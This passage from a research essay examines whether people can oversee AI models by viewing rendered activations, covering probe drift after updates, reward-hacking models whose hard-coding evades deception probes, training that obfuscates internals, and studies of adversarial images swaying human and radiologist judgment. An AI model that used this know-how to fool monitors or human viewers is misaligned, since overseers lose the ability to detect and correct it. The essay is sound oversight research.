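Such side effects were large. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models, without any probe penalty, on a version of the coding task in which a penalty on long answers made hard-coding the best strategy. According to the July 2026 review, the AUC of probes for general deception fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. Guessing gives 0.5, so at the low end of this range the probe usually rated honest programs as more deceptive than cheating ones. Adding a probe penalty didn't make the drift any larger.

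The models seem to have changed their view of hard-coding, since the share of responses that called it acceptable rose from 10–40 percent to 45–65 percent. General deception probes trained after the reinforcement learning also did badly, but a new probe trained on examples from the coding task had an AUC of 1.00. The activations still differed between cheating and honest work, but that difference no longer matched the one between lies and truth.

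A display calibrated on the earlier model would therefore have shown cheating as normal, although nobody had trained the later model to evade the display. Refitting the display with general examples of lying wouldn't have fixed this. The overseers would have needed known cases of cheating on this kind of task, and they may not have such cases for the failures that worry them most.

Routine updates also cause drift. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models, froze them and tested them after 12 kinds of update. Compressing the models by storing their weights with fewer bits lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 2 percent of cases. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, did so in 43 to 54 percent of cases. Probes for private information were affected most and probes for refusals least. Dingeto (2026),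 in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, even though the information they had detected was still present.

This kind of drift is easier to repair. Overseers can run the same inputs through the old and new models and fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, without labeling anything as harmful or harmless. These maps repaired all 111 stale probes in Duan's repair test and restored probe performance in all nine of Dingeto's cases. They might also let an old renderer draw a new model's activations, but neither researcher tested this on a display for people.

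A probe can keep ranking inputs correctly while its alarm threshold becomes wrong. Shire and Kim set thresholds to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with an updated version. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate at least doubled, and in another it fell by at least half. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, although AUC, which measures how well the probe ranks inputs, never changed by more than 0.006. If text were colored using a fixed cutoff, a viewer used to one false alarm per 100 prompts would see 15 and might start ignoring them. Setting a new threshold with stored harmless prompts solved the problem in all nine comparisons where they report testing it. Mapping new activations to old ones often didn't solve it, so overseers may need to do both.

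Human viewers judge displays against their sense of what ordinary ones look like. After an update, someone could refit the renderer quickly, but viewers might need to look at many new examples before they could judge displays again. Overseers could prepare by storing a set of harmless inputs and showing viewers the resulting displays after every update. This is an inference from the probe results, as none of these researchers tested people.

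Training doesn't always make a model's activations drift away from what probes can read. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* describes training a model to invent fewer facts, with rewards from probes that ran on a frozen copy of the original model. After about 360 training steps, the probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. The frozen copy also kept the reward from drifting, since it always processed text in the same way. An overseer could display a frozen copy's activations for the same reason, but they would show how the original model processes the text, not what the trained model is computing.

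### How much a viewer's verdicts reveal

Training would put the same kinds of pressure on a model if people judged its activations. In a comment on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), its author, Steven Byrnes, says the monitor could be a team of researchers who study the activations for a week and then score them from 0 to 10 for scheming. If their score affects the reward, training can push the model toward activations that mislead them, as it would with a probe.

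But people give training much less to work with. The following comparison is an argument from information theory, and no experiment has tested it with viewers. It concerns an answer of 500 tokens from a layer with 4,096 activations per token:

| Feedback | What training receives | Does it show which activations to change? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe in the loss | 4,096 numbers per token | Yes |
| Probe in the reward | One number for the answer | No |
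| Viewer's yes or no | At most one bit for the answer | No |

A thousand yes-or-no verdicts carry at most 1,000 bits, and they reach that limit only if viewers approve half of the displays and reject half unpredictably. If they reject 1 percent, each verdict carries an average of 0.08 bits:

−0.01 × log₂(0.01) − 0.99 × log₂(0.99) ≈ 0.08

The thousand verdicts then carry about 80 bits. When the probe is part of the training loss, its gradient contains about two million numbers for this one answer. That count exaggerates the difference, because a linear probe's gradient points along the same weight vector, w, at every token, so most of the numbers are redundant. But the gradient at a single token is enough to show the direction of w, which has 4,096 weights, while a thousand verdicts provide less than one bit per weight.

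The advantage shrinks if developers collect more verdicts. The crowd workers who judged feature visualizations took about seven seconds per verdict. At that pace, a thousand verdicts take about two hours and a million take roughly one working year. The advantage shrinks further if someone trains a surrogate model to predict the verdicts, because the surrogate can evaluate any number of new displays and provide a gradient for each. Its predictions can draw only on the viewers' verdicts and its earlier training, but that training may help a lot if it included human judgments. Experiments with images can measure how well surrogates predict human perception.

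Cundy and Gleave's reward model was a surrogate of this kind for their simulated labelers. In some runs, the trained model stayed honest apparently because the reward model hadn't learned from the few lies that the probe missed. Trained models were generally more deceptive when the reward model was more powerful. Human viewers could likewise seem hard to fool only because the surrogate for them is poor. In that case, a better surrogate would remove the protection even if the viewers stayed the same.

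The number of bits is also a poor guide to their effect. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning on long tasks can yield less than one bit per million tokens, but warns that such figures are only upper limits and that some information is worth far more than the rest. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning sometimes brings large gains in as few as ten steps. It speculates that a few bits are enough when they concern exactly the right goal and the model is already close to reaching it.

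This suggests that a few hundred human verdicts on displays probably couldn't teach a model an elaborate disguise from scratch. They might be enough to make it favor a way of working that it already uses occasionally and that happens to look normal. Human verdicts carry little information, which is a reason to expect the model to adapt more slowly than it would with a probe in the loss, but doesn't guarantee that it won't learn to look normal.

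### The dispute over training on internal signals

Many safety researchers think developers should never train on what interpretability tools reveal. Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", and Zvi Mowshowitz's name for the practice, the most forbidden technique. These researchers argue that such training partly removes bad thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect. Developers then can't use the tools to find out which of the two happened.

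Dingeto's experiments include a clear case of training making a monitor unreliable. When small models were trained to bring their activations closer to the versions that a natural language autoencoder rebuilt, information that probes had been able to read disappeared. Newly trained probes couldn't recover it either, though the models predicted text as well as before. The autoencoder's rebuilding error would have shrunk even as the activations became less informative. The fixed probes for harmfulness failed less severely, since new probes could still find the information that the fixed ones no longer detected.

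Defenders of training models under a monitor argue that the monitor can have blind spots, as long as gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, can't lead the model into them. Developers would have to show this for their own training method. The proof by Taufeeque and colleagues helps because it rules out direct pressure on activations, but their obfuscated policies show that indirect pressure is still possible. Byrnes likewise argues for systems in which the reward can't directly alter the part that the monitor reads, but concedes that such a system would still reinforce an undetected deception that occurred by chance.

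In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues for experiments on training with model internals. Nanda reasons that all training optimizes an imperfect stand-in for good behavior, and sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. A commenter replied that developers who train on outputs can still check the internals, while those who train on the internals may have nothing left to check. Nanda answered that interpretability isn't a single technique, and that other tools may keep working when one fails.

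Nanda was more worried about updating a probe throughout training, which might eventually produce a model that no probe can read. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested this later the same year. After models were trained against updated probes, new linear probes detected harmfulness with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the two original models. For dishonesty, the AUCs were 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. This is good evidence that such training does not quickly damage probes' ability to read a model, but the researchers leave open what stronger optimization would do. The result also covers only what a newly trained probe can find, and an existing display may no longer show that information.

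Dingeto also found that training can make activations easier to read. Dingeto trained small classifiers together with a language model and rewarded the model for keeping chosen content readable. In a model with 160 million parameters, this raised the AUC of independent probes for that content from 0.77–0.80 to at least 0.95. In the best version, the model lost little of its ability to predict text. A developer could use a similar method to support a display, but would have to know in advance what the display should show.

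On this evidence, an absolute ban on training against probes is too strong, provided that an honest answer can earn the reward and developers have a separate way to check the result. The July 2026 review reaches a similar conclusion, partly because people can't read activations anyway, so a probe penalty doesn't damage anything that human auditors rely on. That reason would no longer hold once people oversee models through displays. Developers who want to use both probe training and a display could train on one set of probes and reserve the display for checking. The display would use a different renderer and other layers, and nobody who rates answers would have access to it. Developers would still have to test whether the training had changed what the display shows, because, according to the review, nobody yet knows how closely the failures of different monitors are linked.

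## Experiments on people shown images optimized to sway them

Anyone who wanted to optimize a display to sway people would need a surrogate that reacts as people do. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tested artificial neural networks as surrogates, using photographs. They adjust an image until a network changes its answer, then show the image to people and check whether their answers change too. People are much harder to sway than the networks, but the adjusted images can still influence their answers.

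### Small changes and small biases

An adversarial perturbation is a slight change to an image that makes a network misclassify it. A network may label a perturbed photograph of an elephant as a clock, while a person still sees an elephant with some noise. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether such perturbations also push people toward the network's wrong answer. They optimized the perturbations to fool a group of image classifiers and limited how much any pixel's value could change on a scale from 0 to 255.

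In the first experiment, 38 people saw images briefly and chose between the true class and the one the perturbation favored, such as dog and cat. Each pixel could change by up to 32 levels. As a control, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which preserves the amount of noise but largely removes its effect on networks. People made more errors with the unflipped perturbation, by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points, but changes this large might have covered up parts of the object. A separate group with unlimited time also made more errors (13.5 percent compared with 8.9), and the researchers accept that this may explain some of the effect.

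The three main experiments used smaller changes, from 2 to 16 levels, and had no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like a named class. Both versions showed the same object, so participants couldn't choose between them by identifying the object.

| Participants | The two versions of each photograph | Bias toward the networks' answer |
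|---|---|---|
| 389 | One made more like its own class, one made less like it | 3 to 5 points |
| 396 | One perturbed toward another class, one with that perturbation flipped left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| 389 | Each perturbed toward a different wrong class | 5 to 7 points |

A bias of 5 points means people picked the predicted version 55 percent of the time instead of 50. The three designs make up for each other's weaknesses. In the first, a perturbation might make a cat look more catlike just by sharpening the picture. The flipped control in the second makes this unlikely, but the unflipped versions looked slightly more distorted, so people might have been picking the odder image, though a further test suggested they weren't. In the third, people were asked strange questions, such as which of two omelets looks more like a cat, but their answers about the same pair depended on which class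 the researchers named, so they must have been responding to the question.

Even a change of 2 levels reliably biased people's choices. In the third design, participants shown changes of that size picked the predicted version on 52 percent of trials, while a network not used to make the images picked it on 85.3 percent. People made few errors when classifying a single image, even with changes of 16 levels.

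Small optimized changes to an image pose little risk to oversight when viewers are answering a clear question about an obvious picture. They matter more when the viewer would otherwise be undecided, as with a faint tint or an unfamiliar pattern. Nobody would notice a bias of 2 points in one viewer's record, but it could add up over thousands of verdicts, especially if those verdicts affected training.

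### Stronger effects from robust networks

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports much larger effects from images optimized against robust networks. Developers make a network robust by training it to give the right answer even on images altered to fool it. An optimizer can still fool a robust network, but the changes that succeed tend to look meaningful to people.

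The researchers limited the total change to an image, which they measured as the square root of the summed squares of the changes to its individual values:

total change = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

Each image had 150,528 values between 0 and 1, so the largest possible change was about 388. Two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. The main results used a limit of 30, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.077 per value, or about 20 levels out of 255. The researchers estimated that random noise of this size doesn't stop people from recognizing objects.

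The study recruited 119 people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. When the optimizer used a robust network to push an image away from its true class, about 90 percent of people's answers were wrong. When it pushed images toward a particular class, people chose that class about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Perturbations of the same size from a standard network had almost no effect, and the same was true of blending in a photograph of the target class.

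Showing the images for 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so looking slightly longer offers little protection. The experiments didn't test whether careful inspection would help. People were still less sensitive than the networks. The changes to the images had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as they disrupted those of a similar robust network.

These changes aren't subtle, since people can recognize features of the new animal in the successful images. That isn't very reassuring for an overseer, who never sees what a display would have looked like without the change. A display optimized to look ordinary wouldn't need to resemble the original.

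In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from small groups of neural sites, typically ten, in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The monkeys viewed more than 10,000 photographs, and overnight the researchers fitted a robust network to predict the neural responses. They then used the network to alter new photographs and measured the effect the next day.

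On average, neural activity moved 2.7 standard deviations in the planned direction, about two and a half times as much as the unplanned changes. Four standard deviations cover nearly the whole normal range. The altered photographs looked almost unchanged to the researchers. But the study didn't measure perception, so it doesn't show that such images would change anyone's judgment.

The fitted network also consistently predicted larger effects than the monkeys' neurons showed. Its predictions implied that no single alteration would work on every photograph, so the researchers had to compute a new one each time. If the same is true of displays of a model's activations, the model couldn't disguise a live stream with one learned alteration, because it would have to fit the alteration to each frame.

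### How closely the surrogates match people

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether the success of robust networks means that they see roughly as people do. They searched for images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, with one classifying an image as a lion, for example, and the other as a race car. They made 1,008 such images with an image generator and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes, collecting ten answers per image.

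Exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with each human answer, so their average agreement has to be 50 percent. One classifier could still have matched people's answers nearly every time, but each of the four matched them only between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time. The images were clear enough that the majority answer of the other participants predicted each person's choice about 86 percent of the time. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the classifiers did no better than chance.

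The robust classifiers did better on images designed to make other classifiers disagree, matching people's answers 65 to 72 percent of the time. Another 17 robust classifiers, which the researchers hadn't used to make any of the images, agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time on average. Two participants agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Among these 17, the more robust classifiers didn't give noticeably more human-like answers.

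Reznik and colleagues reconcile this with the earlier results by arguing that robust networks share some of people's sensitivities but place many category boundaries differently than people do. Robust training controls a network's answers only near natural photographs. Gaziv and colleagues mostly started from photographs and made limited changes, while Reznik and colleagues searched more widely and deliberately looked for disagreement. But distance from photographs can't be the whole explanation, because Gaziv and colleagues also steered people's answers when they started from random noise.

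The surrogate's mistakes give an overseer some protection, because a display optimized hard against an imperfect surrogate may score as normal on the surrogate but look odd to a person. This protection will weaken as surrogates improve, and their accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to how much of it remains. Prince (2025) compared a standard network with a robust one that predicted monkey neurons' responses to natural images about as well, but images made with the two networks differed substantially in how well they controlled the neurons.

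*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* discusses how some networks that can't produce images that drive neurons can still predict which images made with other networks will do so. By analogy, a surrogate that is useless for swaying viewers might still help an overseer screen displays for images likely to sway them.

### Can people anticipate a machine's errors?

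An overseer might also hope that anything that fools an automated monitor would look suspicious to a person. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found some support for this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They showed people strange images that networks confidently label as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labeled a bagel, and asked them to guess the network's label. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they were right 74 percent of the time.

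The researchers ran eight experiments on five kinds of image, including patterns resembling television static and photographs with a small altered corner. In each experiment, most participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. With 48 labels on the screen, 88 percent of participants did so. Participants also got better with practice on the images resembling television static.

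Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that the 88 percent figure is easy to misread. It is the share of participants who matched the machine more often than chance. With 48 images and 48 labels, chance is one match, so someone who matched the machine twice and disagreed with it 46 times counted as agreeing. By this measure, about 45 percent of blindfolded participants would also agree with the machine. The average participant matched it on about 10 percent of images, compared with 2 percent by chance.

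In further experiments, Dujmović and colleagues made the alternative labels harder to rule out. One image contained a glowing orange curve that a network labeled a volcano. Most random alternatives, such as a keyboard, are easy to reject, so the researchers offered a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can all look like a glowing curve. Across ten images with alternatives chosen this way, people agreed with the network 28.5 percent of the time, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8 percent of the time.

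The researchers picked the competing labels by eye, which may have made the task unusually hard. But in another experiment, which didn't depend on those labels, they generated new static-like images, showed participants three at a time, and asked which one matched a given class. Agreement was at chance, and no image did significantly better.

Dujmović and colleagues' results are more relevant to oversight, because a viewer watching a live display has no short list of the mistakes a monitor might be making. A person may notice something odd when an image that fools a monitor happens to contain recognizable features, but an overseer can't count on that. The low agreement between people and machines also means that people don't make most of the machine's errors themselves, which is useful when a viewer is asked to judge the display rather than guess what the monitor will do.

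### Radiologists and altered mammograms

Most of these experiments showed ordinary people pictures of everyday objects. A trained viewer of activations would be more like a radiologist, who looks for signs of trouble in images that mean little to untrained people. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested whether radiologists can spot altered mammograms.

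The researchers trained one image generator to add cancerous tissue to normal mammograms and another to remove it from mammograms that showed cancer. The generators also learned to produce images that a separate network would classify as real. The study is unusually relevant because this goal is close to making images look normal.

A diagnostic AI had correctly classified 363 real test images. Altering these images changed its diagnosis for 251 of them (69.1 percent). Removing cancer changed the diagnosis for 42 of 44 images, and adding it did so for 209 of 319.

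Five breast-imaging radiologists judged whether mammograms were real. To get used to the format, they started with 100 mammograms that they knew were real. They then judged another 100 real ones blind, followed by 436 images, half of them altered. For instruction, they studied 100 examples, each showing an original, its altered version and the difference between the two, without further explanation. Finally, they judged 440 new images.

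| Reader's experience | Altered images detected, before → after instruction | Real images recognized, before → after instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

The average detection rate rose from 46 to 49 percent, but the share of real images that readers recognized fell from 83 to 78 percent, so the instruction didn't help overall. After instruction, the radiologist with 13 years' experience caught 14 percentage points more of the altered images but also wrongly rejected 16 points more of the real ones, apparently just from being more suspicious. Only the reader with 12 years' experience clearly got better at telling the two apart. Detection rates alone can be misleading, so an overseer who trains viewers should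 also measure their false alarms.

The AI's 69.1 percent isn't comparable to the 29 to 71 percent of altered images that radiologists failed to detect before instruction, because the AI had to diagnose cancer, while the radiologists had to say whether an image was real. The radiologists weren't asked for a diagnosis, so the study can't show whether the alterations would have misled them less than the AI.

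It's also debatable whether the AI misread the images. If a generator removes every visible sign of a tumor, "no cancer" correctly describes the picture, even though the patient has cancer. A radiologist with perfect eyesight would make the same error. Viewers could be misled in the same way if a renderer left a problem out of an image of a model's activations. In either case, their only defense is to notice that the image looks artificial.

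More recent image generators need no special training to fool radiologists. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues used two general-purpose models to make chest X-rays from written findings. Four radiologists identified 45 percent of the synthetic images and mistook 7.6 percent of the real ones for synthetic. When the generator also had a real, normal X-ray to work from, the radiologists identified only 34 percent. They did better when they saw a synthetic image they had missed next to a real one with the same disease. An overseer could likewise view the live display next to a reference display from operation known to be harmless.

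It also matters whether viewers know what to look for. Tordjman and colleagues asked 17 radiologists whether they had noticed anything unusual about a set of X-rays, some of which were synthetic. According to the medical journal JUCM, only 41 percent recognized the synthetic images as having poor technical quality. Once they knew that some were fake, their average accuracy was above 70 percent. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) notes that years of experience made no difference to accuracy.

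Short training has had limited success with faces too. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, accuracy rose from 67.4 to 71.1 percent in the trained group and barely changed in the untrained group, but the difference between the groups after training wasn't statistically significant.

### Why a vote doesn't remove a shared bias

A majority vote among several viewers helps against unrelated mistakes. If each viewer independently detects a problem with probability p, a majority of three detects it with probability:

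p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each viewer normally detects 60 percent of problems, a majority of three detects 64.8 percent. An optimized display might lower every viewer's rate to 55 percent, a drop within the range of biases that Veerabadran and colleagues measured. The majority's rate would then fall to 57.5 percent. Voting would still help a little, but the majority would lose 7.3 points, compared with 5 for each viewer. Matching the original three viewers would take 15 at the lower rate.

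When independent viewers each catch fewer than half of the fakes, a majority vote catches even fewer. Three viewers who each caught 34 percent, the average for the hardest X-rays in Wang and colleagues' study, would catch only 27 percent by majority. An overseer could instead investigate whenever any one of them objects. That would catch 71 percent of fakes, but the share of real images wrongly rejected would rise from 7.6 percent for a single viewer to 21 percent. For rare, high-stakes decisions, catching more fakes may justify the extra false alarms.

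All these figures assume that viewers make their mistakes independently, but optimized images may mislead everyone on the same displays. Suppose that nobody sees anything wrong on one display in twelve, and that each viewer detects 60 percent of problems on the rest. Their average is again 55 percent, but now a majority vote can't detect more than 92 percent of problems, however many viewers take part. Veerabadran and colleagues found images that swayed separate groups of people in the same direction, so viewers probably share some mistakes. Adding a check that doesn't use the picture may then help more than adding viewers.

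### From edited pixels to a model's activations

In all of these experiments, researchers or their software edited or generated the images directly. A model could change what viewers see only through its activations, which the renderer turns into images, and no known experiment has tested whether a model could sway viewers this way.

This would probably be harder for a model under oversight than for Gaziv and colleagues' optimizer, which could adjust 150,528 values separately and had no other task. The model would have to change its activations while still doing its work, and the experiments on prompting suggest that models can deliberately control only a few dozen directions, with side effects. The renderer might also be unable to draw the change. Furuichi and Tan's pixel art uses only 32 colors, so it cannot show a shift of 2 levels in a pixel's brightness. A coarse display could therefore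 block the most subtle perturbations, though it also hides more of the activations.

The surrogate networks would also be less suitable. The networks in these studies learned from photographs of ordinary objects and predicted which object people would see. No comparable model exists of how a trained viewer judges whether a picture of activations is normal. Such a model would probably have to learn from viewers' judgments, so overseers have a reason to keep records of those judgments private.

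Other differences would make it easier for a model to sway viewers. The researchers restricted their changes to preserve the original image, while a model would have no such limit. Familiarity with dogs also helps people resist a perturbation toward "cat", so changes that hardly affect judgments of animals might affect judgments of an unfamiliar display much more. This is a guess, but overseers could test it by altering recorded activations from harmless runs, passing them through the renderer, and measuring how large a change has to be before viewers' verdicts shift. The test would show how sensitive viewers are to rendered changes in activations, but not whether training would ever lead a model to make such changes.

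## Studies of expert judgment that people cannot put into words

People make some judgments they can't explain, and a surrogate for a human viewer might be harder to build if it had to copy them. Radiologists, for example, can often tell that a mammogram is abnormal after half a second, before they have had time to search it. Ordinary people shown AI-generated faces also respond to something they can't name, but they often draw the wrong conclusion from it.

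### Half a second with a mammogram

Researchers combine a viewer's hit rate (the share of abnormal images flagged) and false alarm rate in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is about 0.5 and z(31%) is about −0.5. Someone who flags 69 percent of abnormal images and 31 percent of normal ones therefore has a d′ of about 1, and someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. A viewer who flags 50 percent of abnormal images and 16 percent of normal ones also has a d′ of about 1. The two viewers are equally good at telling the images apart, but the second needs more evidence before flagging one.

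In earlier experiments, radiologists' d′ was about 1 when they saw mammograms for a quarter of a second and 1.9 when they could look freely. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) tested whether the first impression itself improves with more viewing time in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*. Sixteen radiologists saw each mammogram for half a second. Another 11 could look for as long as they liked, but had to report their gut feeling instead of searching the image. Both groups did better than chance. The second group had a somewhat higher d′ but not a significantly higher AUC, so the extra time made no consistent difference.

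Raat and colleagues also tested 23 students, who first saw a short presentation on mammograms and common signs of abnormality. The students did no better than chance with either viewing time. They rated mammograms from women who later developed cancer as more normal than those from healthy women, apparently because the mammograms from the women who later developed cancer happened to show less dense tissue. New viewers of activations might likewise judge a display by an obvious but irrelevant feature, such as its brightness.

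### Detecting a problem without locating it

In experiments by Karla Evans and colleagues, radiologists briefly viewed a mammogram, said whether it was abnormal, and then marked the abnormality on a blank outline of the breast. They detected abnormalities better than chance but did no better than chance at locating them. Evans and colleagues concluded that the first impression, which they call the gist, comes from the image as a whole. On this view, it gives a radiologist reason to search carefully without showing where to look.

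In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018) challenged this conclusion. They showed 12 experienced readers 160 mammograms, half of which contained a single mass, for either a quarter of a second or a full second. When readers correctly reported a mass in dense tissue after a quarter of a second, 10.8 percent of their clicks landed on it, compared with 4.4 percent by chance. When the researchers also counted clicks within a margin around the mass, the figure rose to 20.4 percent, compared with 9.1 percent by chance.

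Lucky guesses can also look like detecting a mass without knowing where it is. Suppose a reader sees 10 of 20 masses and knows where each one is. If the reader also reports a mass in 30 percent of the images where they see none, they will get about three more correct answers without knowing the location. On the dense images, which were the most similar to those in the original experiments, Carrigan and colleagues found no more cases of apparent detection without location than such guessing would produce. The disagreement may be partly due to the choice of images, since Evans and colleagues also included tissue distortions that have no clear boundary.

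Images without any visible cancer give better evidence for a signal that has no location. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* (2018), Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues asked 23 radiologists to rate 200 mammograms after viewing each for half a second. The table shows how well the median radiologist distinguished each kind of image from mammograms of women who stayed healthy.

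| Mammogram | Median AUC (chance 0.5) |
|---|---|
| Contains a cancer | 0.81 |
| Taken before diagnosis, with signs visible in hindsight | 0.65 |
| Healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other breast | 0.64 |
| Taken before diagnosis, with no visible signs | 0.56 |

The last result, an AUC of 0.56, is only slightly better than guessing, but it is hard to dismiss. Twenty of the 23 radiologists scored above 0.5, and the effect remained when the researchers removed the two images with the highest ratings. Tissue density didn't differ significantly between the groups of images, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

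It also matters which details a display preserves. Raat and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists' d′ fell from 1.06 to 0.26 when researchers removed the fine detail from mammograms, but only to 0.96 when they removed only the coarse structure. A coarse renderer such as Furuichi and Tan's pixel art might therefore discard detail that could give viewers a useful first impression.

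### First impressions are inconsistent

In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (2023), Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues asked 39 radiologists to rate the same 160 mammograms twice, at least a month apart. They measured each radiologist's consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when ratings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Only 13 radiologists reached 0.6, the usual minimum for research, and none reached 0.75, which counts as good. The best-performing third were more consistent than the rest.

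Agreement between radiologists was worse, at 0.31. The researchers warn that a case may be abnormal even if it doesn't make a bad first impression, so radiologists should keep searching. Likewise, an overseer who glances at a display and feels no alarm should keep looking.

Averaging many viewers' ratings removes some of this inconsistency. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021) collected ratings from 19 radiologists who saw 60 cases for half a second each. Individual radiologists had an average AUC of 0.77, and their averaged ratings had an AUC of 0.85. If their errors had been independent, averaging 19 people's ratings would have brought the AUC close to 1. Much of the error must therefore be shared, with most radiologists seeing nothing suspicious in some cancers and something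 suspicious in some healthy breasts.

### What built the skill, and whether viewers of activations could acquire it

The two groups of radiologists in Raat and colleagues' study read about 5,000 scans a year and had practiced for an average of 16 and 22 years. At a steady pace, that is about 80,000 to 110,000 scans each. Many mammogram readings can also eventually be checked, because a biopsy shows whether a suspicious lump is cancer and a later screening may reveal a tumor that an earlier one missed.

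None of these studies separates the effect of learning the outcomes from the effect of seeing many images. But practice without outcomes could teach a viewer only which images are unusual, and most unusual images are probably harmless. Raat and colleagues suggest giving radiologists feedback after every case to see whether it strengthens the first impression, though they expect this might take intensive training.

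Viewers of activations could practice much faster than radiologists do. Overseers can record activations from tasks with known results, such as programming problems where hidden tests expose cheating, and tell the viewer the answer after each display. Crowd workers who judged feature visualizations took seven seconds for each one. At that pace, a viewer could judge 80,000 displays in about 156 hours, or four working weeks.

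Getting the right answers for the cases that matter most would be much harder. A missed cancer usually grows until someone finds it, but a model that deceives its overseers may leave no later evidence. The records would then list that run as harmless, and viewers trained on those records would learn that its display is normal. Overseers could use models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, but viewers might then learn to recognize only those planted problems.

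The skill might also go out of date, because updates can change a model's displays, whereas a radiologist sees the same human anatomy for a whole career. Before relying on trained viewers, an overseer should test them on kinds of misbehavior they did not see in training. The test should include harmless displays that match the misbehavior displays in brightness, color and other obvious properties.

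### AI-generated faces

People have had far more practice with faces than any radiologist has had with mammograms, but until recently almost none of it involved telling real faces from artificial ones. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025), Kramer, Jones and colleagues had ChatGPT create an image of an invented person to match each of 96 real photographs. They adjusted the color, brightness and blur of the synthetic images so that these features wouldn't reveal which images were synthetic, and asked 110 people to judge whether each face was real or computer-generated. The researchers estimated that people correctly identified only about 20 percent of the synthetic faces and 62 percent of the real ones.

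The average d′ was −0.50. People who saw no difference would have scored about 0, so these participants must have responded to some difference and interpreted it backwards. Researchers call this effect hyperrealism. One explanation is that image generators tend to produce faces close to the average, which people find familiar. A model under pressure to look normal might likewise produce displays that are more typical than those from its ordinary operation, and viewers might find them especially reassuring.

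Knowing the person didn't help people spot fakes. When Kramer and colleagues repeated the experiment with celebrities, people who knew a face well correctly identified more of the real photographs than people who didn't (79 percent compared with 59), but slightly fewer of the synthetic ones (29 percent compared with 34). Familiarity seems to have made them more willing to accept an image as real. Placing a labeled real photograph on each side of the image in question did help, raising the share of synthetic faces people identified from 32 percent to 56 percent. This supports placing a reference display beside the live one, provided that the reference run was harmless.

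People did better in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), where they said "real" more often for real faces than for synthetic ones. The synthetic faces came from a diffusion model, a newer type of image generator than the ones that first produced hyperrealism. But the type of generator can't fully explain the difference, because Kramer and colleagues' faces also came from a diffusion model.

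A little feedback can correct the backwards interpretation. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary people with super-recognizers, who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces. Some participants first had about five minutes of training, in which they saw examples of common flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and then judged ten faces and learned the answer after each.

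| Group | d′ without training | d′ with training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognizers | 0.02 | 0.74 |

Training helped the two groups by similar amounts. Gray and colleagues take this as a sign that super-recognizers' advantage comes from something other than spotting the flaws, since otherwise they would have had less to learn. If so, a written checklist can add to a skill people cannot put into words, and an overseer might do best to choose viewers with a talent for the task and then train them.

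### Memory, eye movements and brain recordings

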